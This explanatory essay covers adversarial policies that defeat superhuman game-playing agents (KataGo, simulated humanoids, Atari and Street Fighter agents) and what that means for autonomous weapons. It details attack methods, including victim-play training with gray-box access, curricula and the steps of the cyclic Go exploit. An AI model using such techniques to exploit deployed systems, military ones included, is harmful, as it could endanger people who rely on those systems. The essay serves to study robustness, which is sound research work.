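# Defeats of superhuman game-playing AI and what they imply for autonomous weapons

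## Self-play, best responses and what it means to exploit an agent

Computer programs now play Go and several other competitive games better than any human. Researchers call such programs superhuman, which here means only that they are stronger than the best people in ordinary play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) showed that some superhuman Go programs lose repeatedly to opponents that most amateurs could beat. These opponents win by steering the game toward a specific flaw in one particular program. Simulated robots and programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II have lost in comparable ways, though there is less evidence for the video games.

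The defeats matter outside the games because of an argument about weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without waiting for a person to approve each attack, and the usual case for building one rests on speed. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, gave the short version at a forum in December 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." People can watch what the machine does, on his account, but if they try to intervene they give up the time it has gained them. The idea is older than the current technology. Patriot and Aegis, two American air and missile defense systems, have long had fully automated modes for attacks too fast or too numerous for their crews, as Breaking Defense (2024) points out. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine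 Speed* puts the dilemma fairly: when only one side runs at machine speed, a human review step can be a safeguard and a structural disadvantage at once. (The slogan "speed wins" in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) concerns something else, namely how quickly the armed forces adopt AI.)

The discussion so far compares reaction times, but in Go the slower side won when it knew the faster side's flaw. Human experts who had learned to exploit that flaw beat the programs without a computer's help. Whether the same could happen to a weapon depends on how its software learned to fight and on what an enemy can find out about it. Public evidence on military systems is sparse, so much of the argument has to rest on game theory.

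### Policies and best responses

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. It is usually a neural network and may involve chance. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as Go, chess or rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The best response to a fixed policy is the policy that scores highest against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is guaranteed to score, on average, at least the value of the game against any opponent. The value of the game is the average result when both sides play optimally.

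Most policies fall short of that guarantee, and exploitability measures by how much. It is what a best response gains against an agent beyond the value of the game under optimal play. In the notation of *StratFormer* (2026), slightly simplified, the exploitability of a policy σ is

ε(σ) = v(BR(σ), σ) − v*

where BR(σ) is the best response to σ, v(BR(σ), σ) is what that best response earns on average, and v* is what the same player would earn if both sides played optimally.

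Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the value of the game is zero. An opponent has three pure replies, and no mixture of them can do better than the best one.

| Reply | Earnings per game against the 50/30/20 player | Earnings per game against an equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 0 |
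| Always paper | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0 |
| Always scissors | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0 |

The best response is to play paper every time, and the player's exploitability is 0.3. Playing all three moves with equal probability is the equilibrium, and its exploitability is zero.

Two features of this example recur in every case that follows. First, always playing paper is the right strategy against this one player but a bad one in general, since anyone who notices will switch to scissors and win every time. Second, the biased player still breaks even against an opponent who uses the equal mix, so a flaw of this kind can go unnoticed through any number of games, even against perfect opposition, until someone deliberately exploits it.

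### Self-play and its guarantee

In self-play, an agent improves by playing against current or past copies of itself. These opponents are always available and always about the right strength, which keeps the games close. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that an agent training against a much weaker opponent learns almost nothing, because it wins nearly every game whatever it does.

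The simplest form of self-play trains each new policy to beat the one just before it. This works well if a policy that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones, but that isn't true in rock-paper-scissors. If the first agent always plays rock, the next version learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock. Each version wins every game against the previous one, which is the largest possible improvement, yet after three steps the agent is back where it started. Its exploitability was 1, the maximum, throughout. Game theorists call a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A non-transitive.

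One remedy is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. Each player chooses the best response to the average of all the opponent's past moves, instead of only the latest one. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the players' averages converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors when a fixed order settles ties. Each player chooses rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last. After 900 rounds, each has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. The best response to that average scores 20 points over 900 games, or about 0.02 per game. After 90,000 rounds, it scores about 0.002 per game.

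However, Robinson's theorem covers only the average policy, not the latest one. A fictitious player repeats the same move for long runs, and an opponent who knows the move can win every game until the run ends. To get the theorem's guarantee, a player has to use the average by drawing at random from its whole history of policies.

Convergence can also be very slow. In rock-paper-scissors, halving the exploitability of the average strategy takes four times as many rounds, and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at this rate in all zero-sum games. Wang refuted the conjecture with a game that has ten actions per player. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that there is no limit to how slow the rate can be. In one of their games, which is still very small at 76 actions per player,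 halving the distance to equilibrium eventually takes about 256 times as many rounds. These games are contrived, and fictitious play may converge much faster in ordinary ones.

Go has roughly 10^170 decision points, too many for the theorem's assumptions to hold. Nobody can compute an exact best response, so a neural network learns a fairly good one by trial and error. The exact average is also too large to store, so a second network may learn to imitate it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) sets out the theory behind this kind of approximation, and a version of the convergence result tolerates approximate responses, provided the errors shrink toward zero. But nobody can certify that the errors shrink in positions the network has never encountered. Self-play leaves out many positions because it generates only the games that copies of the agent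 play, so flaws that the copies never exploit remain. Wang, Gleave and colleagues observe that this sort of training does tend to remove flaws that are easy to find, because some copy exploits them and later versions learn to respond.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested whether methods built on fictitious play are less exploitable in practice. They used five large games with hidden information, where they could compute exploitability exactly. Over more than 7,000 training runs, deep-learning methods derived from fictitious play and from two other game-theoretic procedures did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network toward the actions that have led to good results. The theorem gave no detectable advantage under these conditions, which are far from its assumptions.

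### Whether cycles fade as players get stronger

How much this matters depends on how cyclic a game is, and theorists disagree about that, or at least stress different things. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, every agent has a rating, and the result between two agents is the difference of their ratings. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses to others. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Where the cyclic part is large, self-play can make an agent better against one opponent and worse against another, with no overall progress. Algorithms that trained against a population of opponents greatly outperformed self-play in both of their test games, which were Colonel Blotto, in which each side divides limited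 forces among several battlefields, and a smoothed variant of it.

They also warn that an agent that looks inferior to another may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has seen yet. Someone who had seen only rock and paper, for example, would conclude that paper is the better move.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), including Balduzzi, accept the cycles in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* but place most of them well below the top level of play. They hypothesise that all the possible strategies for a game, stacked by strength, form the shape of a spinning top, with a few very weak strategies at the bottom, a very wide middle of mediocre ones that beat each other in cycles, and a narrow peak where skill decides nearly everything.

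"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the bulge is enormous by constructing a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies in Go. Two players could spend the opening placing stones that don't decide the game, using the placements as a code to tell each other which strategy each is following. They then look up the pair of strategies in a prearranged table, and whichever player the table marks as the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including a cycle, and half a Go board has room for a code long enough to make one of this length. No one trying to win would play like this, which fits the hypothesis that the long cycles lie among weak strategies.

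The evidence for the peak is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine games that people play. For the board games, they generated around a thousand agents each by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds, and they found the predicted shape. If this shape holds generally, it is reassuring, because self-play may cycle early in training but an agent that reaches superhuman strength is past most of the cycling.

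The Go defeats are the main evidence against that reassurance, because the winning opponents beat a top program but lose to ordinary amateurs. The conflict arises partly because the experiment used Go on a three-by-three board and sampled search programs of varying depth, with no agent trained to beat a particular rival. The sorting method also contributes. Czarnecki and colleagues find the equilibrium mixture of all the agents in a sample, call its members the top cluster, remove them, and repeat. Suppose the sample consists of a superhuman program, an amateur whom it beats, and a specialist trained against the program, which beats the program but loses to the amateur. The procedure puts all three in the top cluster, including the amateur. A narrow peak may therefore show only that nobody had yet trained the specialists.

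Czarnecki and colleagues concede part of this. They note that training algorithms sometimes find weak strategies that happen to beat the required opponents, and suggest that cycles may be a bigger problem for algorithms than for people. They recommend training against a large and varied population of opponents. The best-known example is league training, which includes agents dedicated to finding weaknesses.

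Another reason for caution in extending the spinning top to weapons is that the explanation for its shape depends on what people enjoy. They keep playing games in which practice improves their results, so the games that survive have a strong transitive component, but nobody selected war for that reason. Blotto, a game about dividing forces, did not have the shape when Czarnecki and colleagues tested it, because the number of strategies a player had to mix kept growing with skill. Blotto is very stylized, and air combat may resemble it no more than it resembles Go. Still, the hypothesis covers games that people play for sport, and extending it to combat would need a separate argument.

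### Average-case and worst-case strength

Tournaments and online ladders usually express strength as an Elo rating, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Every player has one number r, and the predicted chance that A beats B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r_A − r_B)))

where α is a scaling constant. One number per player cannot represent a cycle. Given rock, paper and scissors, the best the formula can do is to rate them equally and predict even odds in games whose results are certain. Nor is this a problem only for toy games: *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of transitivity among Go programs and in records of human chess.

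A rating also has a more basic limit, because it measures only average-case strength against the opponents the agent happened to play. Worst-case strength is the agent's result against whichever possible opponent does best against it, and exploitability is the value of the game minus that result. Average-case and worst-case strength can differ greatly. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against ordinary opponents but only 3% against one that exploits a flaw in its play. If that opponent appears once in a thousand games, the overall win rate falls from 95% to 94.9%, and the rating hardly changes. But an enemy in war chooses how to fight, and once it had found the flaw, it would exploit it every time.

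*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured such a gap in Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game. A near-equilibrium opponent won 0.72 points per game from an agent trained by a standard method. An opponent trained specifically against the same agent won roughly 2.2 points per game, or 4.46 over the two seats. An exact calculation showed that the agent was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing moves at random.

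This distinction matters for Kendall's more recent advice. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reports him as saying that the machine should decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person, so long as one is confident that it does. One of his examples was a rifleman facing pop-up targets on an Army range, a task at which he could easily imagine AI being perfect. But pop-up targets don't adapt to the shooter, so a perfect score against them is average-case evidence. A system could earn that score even if some odd movement by a real enemy would make it hold its fire every time.

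No one can measure an agent's worst case directly in large games, because finding an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree. That is barely feasible for the smaller forms of two-player poker and infeasible for Go. Developers therefore fall back on head-to-head results, which *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the standard measure in large games. Timbers and colleagues instead approximate the best response. Once the policy of the agent under attack, the victim, is fixed, the victim becomes part of the environment, and an attacker can use ordinary trial-and-error learning to search for a way to beat it. The result is an adversarial policy, which is trained to beat a particular victim through legal play, whether or not it plays well against anyone else. Training one usually requires gray-box access, which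 means being able to run a copy of the victim and see its outputs but not its internal weights. An attacker without a copy has to hope for transfer, which means that an exploit developed on one system also works against another.

Exploitability alone is a crude measure in games that end in a win or loss. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as one that resigns on the first move, because the best response beats both every time. They propose also measuring how much training it takes to find the exploit. That seems the right measure for a weapon too, since perfect play is unattainable in anything as complicated as Go and some flaw is bound to exist. A successful attack sets a lower bound on exploitability and an upper bound on the training needed to find the exploit, but a failed attack sets neither, because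 someone with more computing power or a more unusual idea may still succeed.

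## Simulated robots beaten by opponents that behave strangely

The first adversarial policies beat simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents solely to beat humanoid runners, soccer players and wrestlers that a team at OpenAI had trained by self-play. In two of the contests, the winning opponents never stood up.

Earlier attacks on such agents used a method from image recognition, in which the attacker adds faint noise to the picture an agent receives so that the agent misreads it. This requires control of the agent's sensors, which an attacker outside the laboratory rarely has. Other drivers can affect what a self-driving car's camera picks up, but they can't alter individual pixels or make a building disappear. Gleave and colleagues therefore let the attacker influence the agent only by moving a body in the same environment, as any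 other participant could.

### How the attack works

The attack assumes that the victim's policy is fixed, so the victim does not learn from its defeats. Gleave and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, since further training could introduce new faults. Even if the victim kept learning, an attacker could train an imitation of it, or buy the product and periodically reset it to its factory settings. The attacker has gray-box access to the victim and can play against it an unlimited number of times.

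The adversary then takes the place of the victim's usual opponent and controls only its own joints. The simulator prevents limbs from passing through each other and limits how far each joint can move. Each agent observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. The adversary can therefore change part of the input to the victim's network by moving.

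As in any search for a best response, the fixed victim becomes part of the adversary's environment. Suppose the simulation is in state s, the adversary takes action a_α and the victim takes action a_ν. The next state follows from the physics, T(s, a_α, a_ν), so the adversary faces a game for one player:

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from the victim's policy π_ν(· | s)

The adversary receives a positive reward at the end of each episode if it won and a negative one if it lost or drew. It gets no reward for standing, blocking or otherwise behaving like an athlete. It learns by proximal policy optimization, a common policy-gradient method that OpenAI had also used to train the victims.

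The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. These figures leave out the earlier search for good training settings, in which the researchers tried 100 random combinations.

### What the adversaries did

In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker, trained by self-play alongside the runner, won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, even though it collapsed at the start and lay contorted without touching the runner.

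Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) describes a typical episode in which the goalkeeper drops to the ground and wiggles its legs, and the kicker dances sideways, stamps its feet, waves an arm and falls over. Adversarial goalkeepers beat most of the kickers more often than ordinary goalkeepers did. But this contest makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is, because the goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score. Even goalkeepers that lay limp or moved at random won as often as 30% to 50% of the time.

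In sumo wrestling a fighter that falls over loses, so the adversary could not win by collapsing. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. It won 87% of its matches against one victim, which usually fell while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims it won 63% and 44%, which was worse than ordinary opponents did. Some of the adversary's wins may depend on a rule change. OpenAI's version of the game declared a tie if a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it, but Gleave and colleagues counted the fall as a loss, to allow for attacks without contact.

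The attack worked best in the two contests where the victim had to accomplish something and the adversary won by default if it failed. In an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave said that early attempts with the kicker as the adversary went less well. He suspected that such attacks exist but are harder to learn, since the kicker would have to disable the goalkeeper, get up again and score. An enemy facing an autonomous weapon may often have the easier task, because it can gain a lot just by making the weapon miss.

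### Blinding the victim

The videos suggest that the adversaries confuse their victims, but a body on the ground could also win by getting in the way. To separate these explanations, Gleave and colleagues blinded the victims. They replaced the part of the input that gives the opponent's position with a constant, taken from a typical starting position, and left the victim's network and the adversary as they were. The results for You Shall Not Pass were:

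| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Blinded | 78% | 1% at most |

Blinding made the runner worse against an ordinary blocker, as expected, but the blinded runner won 99% of the time against the adversary. If the adversary had been winning by obstruction, it would have done at least as well against a blinded runner, since its body would have been just as much of an obstacle. Blinding removed only the information about the adversary's posture, so that information must have caused the defeats. The other contests showed the same tendency, but less strongly.

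This could not happen to an ideal reasoner, because extra information does no harm if it is weighed properly or ignored. The runner's network had learned to react to its opponent's posture, and it kept reacting when the posture no longer provided useful information.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent could beat the victims as the adversary had, using one opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force. Both must have been unfamiliar to victims that had only met trained opponents, yet they won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. OpenAI's team had also pushed one of the victims with random forces, and it coped well. The adversary's success therefore depended on the particular way it behaved. A statistical model of the victims' internal activity, fitted to games against ordinary opponents, gave the lowest likelihood to activity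 during games against the adversary, slightly below that for the random opponent. Gleave and colleagues suggest that such a model might be used to detect an attack and switch the victim to a more cautious policy, though they did not test this.

Gleave told Filan that nobody understood well why these postures work. His best guess was that self-play teaches an agent to use any cue that helps against its usual opponent. If the way a goalkeeper faces predicts which way it will dive, the kicker may learn to step the other way. A goalkeeper that twists far beyond the normal range could then make the kicker step so far that it loses its balance.

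The blinding test also reveals a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. The sighted runner does better against ordinary blockers but worse against the adversary, so neither version is better overall. This surprised the researchers because the real sports are roughly transitive, and professional soccer players reliably beat amateurs. The test does not settle whether such cycles persist at the top of a game, because the victims, though among the best agents of their kind at the time, were far below the level of human professionals.

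### How much of the victim's input the adversary controls

The adversary influences 24 of the numbers a humanoid victim observes. To see whether this matters, Gleave and colleagues repeated the sumo contest with four-legged bodies called ants, where the adversary influences only 15. The adversary's win rate fell to at most 12%. They conclude that a victim is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of its input, as was already known for image classifiers.

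The ants' greater stability weakens the comparison, as Gleave acknowledged in the interview. An ant has four legs and a low center of mass, so it hardly ever falls over, while a humanoid has to balance constantly. This may be why the ants resisted the attack. Putting an ant against a humanoid would help to separate the two explanations, but the researchers used only OpenAI's finished agents, which did not include such a pairing.

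Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, later isolated the effect better using Simple Push, a simple game of movement on a plane in which the standard attack failed. They then let each player send the other one of a fixed set of messages at every step. The messages had no effect on the game or the score, and an optimal player would ignore them. The attack still failed with fewer than 25 possible messages but succeeded with 50 or more. Balance plays no part in this game, so the extra input alone made the victim vulnerable. But they also found successful attacks in a second small game without messages, so the amount of input needed may be quite low.

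### Retraining and its limits

An obvious repair is adversarial training, in which the victim trains further against the opponent that beat it. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) reports that the team tried this for 20 million steps, as many as the adversary had used. The victim played half of its episodes against the adversary and half against an ordinary opponent, to preserve its normal skills. It learned to beat that adversary and lost only a little strength in ordinary play. But repeating the attack on the retrained victim produced a new adversary that also won.

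The new adversary tripped the victim instead of flailing on the ground. Gleave takes this as a sign that the retrained policy was meaningfully more robust, because confusing it was no longer enough to win. That seems fair, but the victim was still losing, and the team could not know how many more rounds of retraining it would need.

The same project also showed why ordinary training had missed the flaw. The team took the victim's regular opponents, which already won a fair share of games, and trained them further against the frozen victim, but they did not improve. Only opponents that started from random behavior found the exploit. Gleave told Filan that he had expected those attempts to fail, because a beginner almost never beats a competent victim and so gets almost no reward to learn from. His colleague Michael Dennis kept trying until it worked. The self-play agents had reached a local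 equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by small changes to its play, although a very different opponent could still win easily. A tester who starts with competent, conventional opponents may stop at the same point and wrongly conclude that the agent is sound.

Czempin and Gleave suspected that retraining had failed because the victim faced too few kinds of opponents. They trained a main agent against a population of opponents that had the same design but different random starting weights. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the main agent, so training with n opponents took n + 1 times as many steps in total as the main agent's own training.

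They tested this in Simple Push, with the message channel, and in Laser Tag, where two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. In Laser Tag, agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost, on average, to adversaries trained for fewer than 15 million, although some agents held out much better than others. Using a population of 80 took the defender about 80 times as much training. The adversary then needed almost twice as many steps, but adversaries that kept training still got ahead in the end.

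The defense needed far fewer opponents in Simple Push. In that game, only the defender's input shows which of two landmarks is the real target, so the aggressor must infer it from the defender's movements. Training the aggressor against two opponents protected it about as well as training it against sixteen. An adversary then needed at least as many training steps as the victim to gain an advantage, and its lead was modest even after twice as many. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and they think Simple Push has only a few. They concede that the method is unlikely to stop a sophisticated adversary such as a nation-state, which is the kind that matters for weapons.

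### Fresh exploiters against video-game agents

Other researchers have used the same kind of attack to compare training methods. They train a new opponent, called an exploiter, against each agent and use its results to estimate how exploitable the agent is. Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), includes two sets of these measurements, taken from papers published in 2022 and 2024. Both sets concern video games, not robots.

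The earlier set covers five two-player Atari games and a simple volleyball game. Neither side has an advantage in these games, so an exploiter that averages more than zero points has found a weakness. In Boxing, the exploiter outscored the agent trained by self-play by about 99 points and the one trained by fictitious self-play by about 94, even though both agents came from the least exploitable of several training runs. Some of the self-play agents had learned to hide in a corner. Hiding works against opponents that have never had to look there, but the exploiter learned to reach the corner and then scored almost at will.

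Ding and colleagues' own method, Nash-DQN, did much better. It estimates the payoff of every pair of actions and computes an equilibrium of those payoffs before each move. In Boxing, the exploiter lost to it by about 90 points, which means only that the search for a weakness failed. A real best response would at least break even by copying the agent, so that figure can't be the agent's true exploitability.

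The later set comes from the fighting game Street Fighter II, with both sides playing the same character. The researchers also computed Elo ratings for this set. The table shows the best agent from each of four training methods, with separate figures for playing on the left and right of the screen.

| Training method | Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
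| Each side learns independently | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Best responses to an equilibrium mixture of earlier agents | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

An exploiter that gained nothing would win 50% of the time. The agents' ratings differ by as much as 600 points, yet a newly trained exploiter beat every one of them nearly all the time. League training, which already includes exploiters, produced the highest rating but hardly reduced the exploiter's success. People also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment. However, none of the agents was superhuman, and the game's built-in opponent could defeat most of them, so the figures do not show how well the same methods would protect a much stronger agent.

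### From simulated bodies to vehicles

Gleave told Filan that he chose robotics partly because it was one of the fields where reinforcement learning was starting to leave the laboratory. Simulated robots also resemble vehicles more closely than board games do. Go players take turns, and a stone stays where a player puts it. A simulated humanoid has to keep adjusting the forces on its joints while its opponent moves, and momentum carries each error forward, so one bad step can lead to a fall that no later action prevents. Aircraft and ground vehicles face much the same problem, so an opponent may be able to defeat one just by provoking a badly judged turn.

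A Go program can also search through possible continuations before choosing a move, whereas these robots acted directly on their networks' output. In 2020 Gleave expected search to make an attack much harder, and he and other researchers later tested this by applying the same threat model to Go.

The simulation leaves out much that would matter in the field. The victims received exact joint positions, while a real vehicle has to estimate an opponent's movements from imperfect sensors. Sensor errors could spoil an exploit that depends on a precise posture, or they could give an enemy something else to exploit. The adversaries also risked nothing by lying still, but an enemy who did so in front of a real weapon might be shot.

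The defender may also benefit from having fewer dimensions of its opponent to observe. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid aircraft, far fewer than the 24 that the humanoid adversary could influence, and an aircraft can't adopt any orientation without changing its flight path. But describing a formation of aircraft takes many more numbers than describing a single one. As Filan pointed out in the interview, an agent with memory also responds to the sequence of its opponent's movements, which gives even an opponent with a simple body many more ways to affect the agent.

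## How Go programs stronger than any human were beaten

Go is a harder test of adversarial policies than the simulated robots were, because the best Go programs beat human professionals and examine hundreds or thousands of possible continuations before each move. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They found two flaws. A simple rule fixed one, but KataGo still lost most of its games to attacks on the other, even when it examined ten million positions per move. People have since learned to exploit this second flaw by hand.

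### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

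A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it against correct play. The usual way to make a group safe is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone in either one would have no liberties, so the move is illegal or pointless, depending on the rules. A group with no eyes and no room to make them is dead even while still on the board, since the opponent can capture it at any time.

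A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores a point for every stone of theirs on the board and every empty intersection that only their stones surround. White receives extra points for moving second, 6.5 in these matches. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computers need an automatic procedure, and the one in these matches removes a stone only if it would be dead even if the opponent stopped defending.

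### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu published KataGo in 2019. Its neural network takes in a position and produces two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. KataGo combines them in a tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Starting from the current position, the search moves down the tree. When it is KataGo's turn in a position x, it goes to the next position c with the highest value of

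V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average of the network's estimates for c and everything searched beyond it, p(c) is the probability that the policy output gives to the move leading to c, S(x) and S(c) are the numbers of positions searched so far from x and c onward, and α is a constant. The first term favors moves with high average estimates so far, and the second favors moves that have a high p(c) but have hardly been searched. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the continuation that is worst for KataGo. Whenever the search reaches a new position, it adds the position to the tree, gets the network's estimate and updates the averages. Each addition is called a visit, and after a set number of visits KataGo usually plays the move it has searched most.

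KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its network's policy output learns to imitate the moves the search chooses, and the value output learns to predict who will win. A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better examples to learn from. But the search also inherits the network's blind spots, because the policy output largely decides which continuations the search examines, and the value output evaluates the positions where they stop. The search can correct a bad estimate only if it follows a continuation far enough for the consequences to appear on the board.

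Even without search, the version that Wang and colleagues attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player. They estimate that it became superhuman at a little over 128 visits per move, and that at 512 visits its Elo rating was more than 600 points above the best human's, which implies a win rate of about 97% against that player. These estimates come from a chain of comparisons that starts with another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals in the world's top 30. The method assumes that strength is transitive, which is reasonable for ordinary opponents, but the attack showed that it fails for some others.

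### Training an adversary against a frozen program

The threat model was the same as for the robots, so the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Wang and colleagues trained it using KataGo's learning method with three changes.

In a training procedure called victim-play, the adversary plays against the victim, whose weights stay fixed, instead of against a copy of itself. It learns only from its own turns because it is meant to exploit the victim, not imitate it. Its network starts from random weights, like those of the robots' adversaries, because gray-box access doesn't include the victim's weights.

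The adversary's search also predicts the victim's replies by sampling from the policy output of the victim's own network. An ordinary search assumes a strong reply to every move, so it rejects any trap that a good player would avoid. The adversary's search can choose a move that would be bad against other opponents, as long as this victim is likely to answer it badly. The standard version assumes the victim plays without search. A more accurate version runs the victim's whole search at each of its simulated turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits.

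The third change was a curriculum of increasingly strong victims, since a beginner would learn little from losing every game to the latest KataGo. KataGo's developers publish old versions of its network, so the adversary could start against an early one and move to a later one each time it won more than half its games. Once it had reached the latest network, the researchers increased the victim's search in steps, and before most steps the adversary had to win 75% of its games. The adversary could also learn something from games it lost, because KataGo's learning method trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point.

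The adversary's network was small, and evaluating a position with it took about a fiftieth of the computation that the latest KataGo network needed. Wang and colleagues tracked the computation used in training as well as the win rate, because anyone with enough computing power could beat KataGo by training a better Go program. An adversary that truly exploits KataGo should take much less computation to train than a better program would, and it should lose to players whom KataGo beats easily.

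### The pass exploit and the rule that stopped it

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the latest KataGo network playing without search. Training it took about 20 days on one standard graphics processor, or 0.13% of KataGo's training, which the researchers estimated at 15,881 such days or more.

This adversary secured one corner of the board and left the rest to KataGo. It then placed a few stones inside KataGo's territory, where any human player would consider them dead, and passed. KataGo also passed, ending the game, and lost under the automatic count. The adversary received all the points in its corner because KataGo had no stones there. The empty points in KataGo's much larger area bordered stones of both colors, so they counted for neither side.

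KataGo could have won by playing on and capturing the stray stones. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times and won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its last move, it estimated that it had a better than 99.5% chance of winning and would win by about 135 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so the positions are not inherently hard for a network to judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged them because they were very different from the positions in its self-play games.

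*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit because it works only under computer rules. Two human players would have agreed that KataGo had won. But KataGo had trained under the computer rules more than any others, and the researchers had turned off its optional features for playing more like a human, so it failed at the task it had trained for. The paper adds that the flaw may have lasted for years because it didn't affect games against people, who might otherwise have found it.

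KataGo needed only a little search to defeat this adversary. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used eight visits per move, and it could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more. When the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, its win rate at eight visits rose to 88%, but it won only 8% of its games at 16 visits.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that stopped the exploit without any search. Under this rule, KataGo cannot pass while it has a legal move outside its permanent territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The patched KataGo was only slightly weaker than the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits.

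However, the rule created a new flaw. In a position called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever player fills one of them loses stones. Both players should leave such a position alone, but a program that may not pass eventually has to play there. Another adversary beat the patched program by learning to set up seki positions consistently, although it lost to the original program.

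### The cyclic exploit

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack against the patched program, using a 28-step curriculum in which the last victim used 131,072 visits per move. Training took about 2,223 processor days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary played only about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, but much of the computation went into the victim's long searches. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

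The adversary did not find its final strategy at once. About 40% of the way through training, it was winning by luring KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could capture. This worked against the latest network without search but almost never against 4,096 visits. Later it came to rely on large groups that loop around and connect to themselves. The researchers call the strategy the cyclic exploit, and it works in roughly these steps:

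1. The adversary places a small group in an area where KataGo is strong, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring.
2. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside, often with moves that KataGo leaves unanswered.
3. It fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures the whole ring before KataGo defends it.

The adversary must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. KataGo can save the ring by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to a safe group elsewhere.

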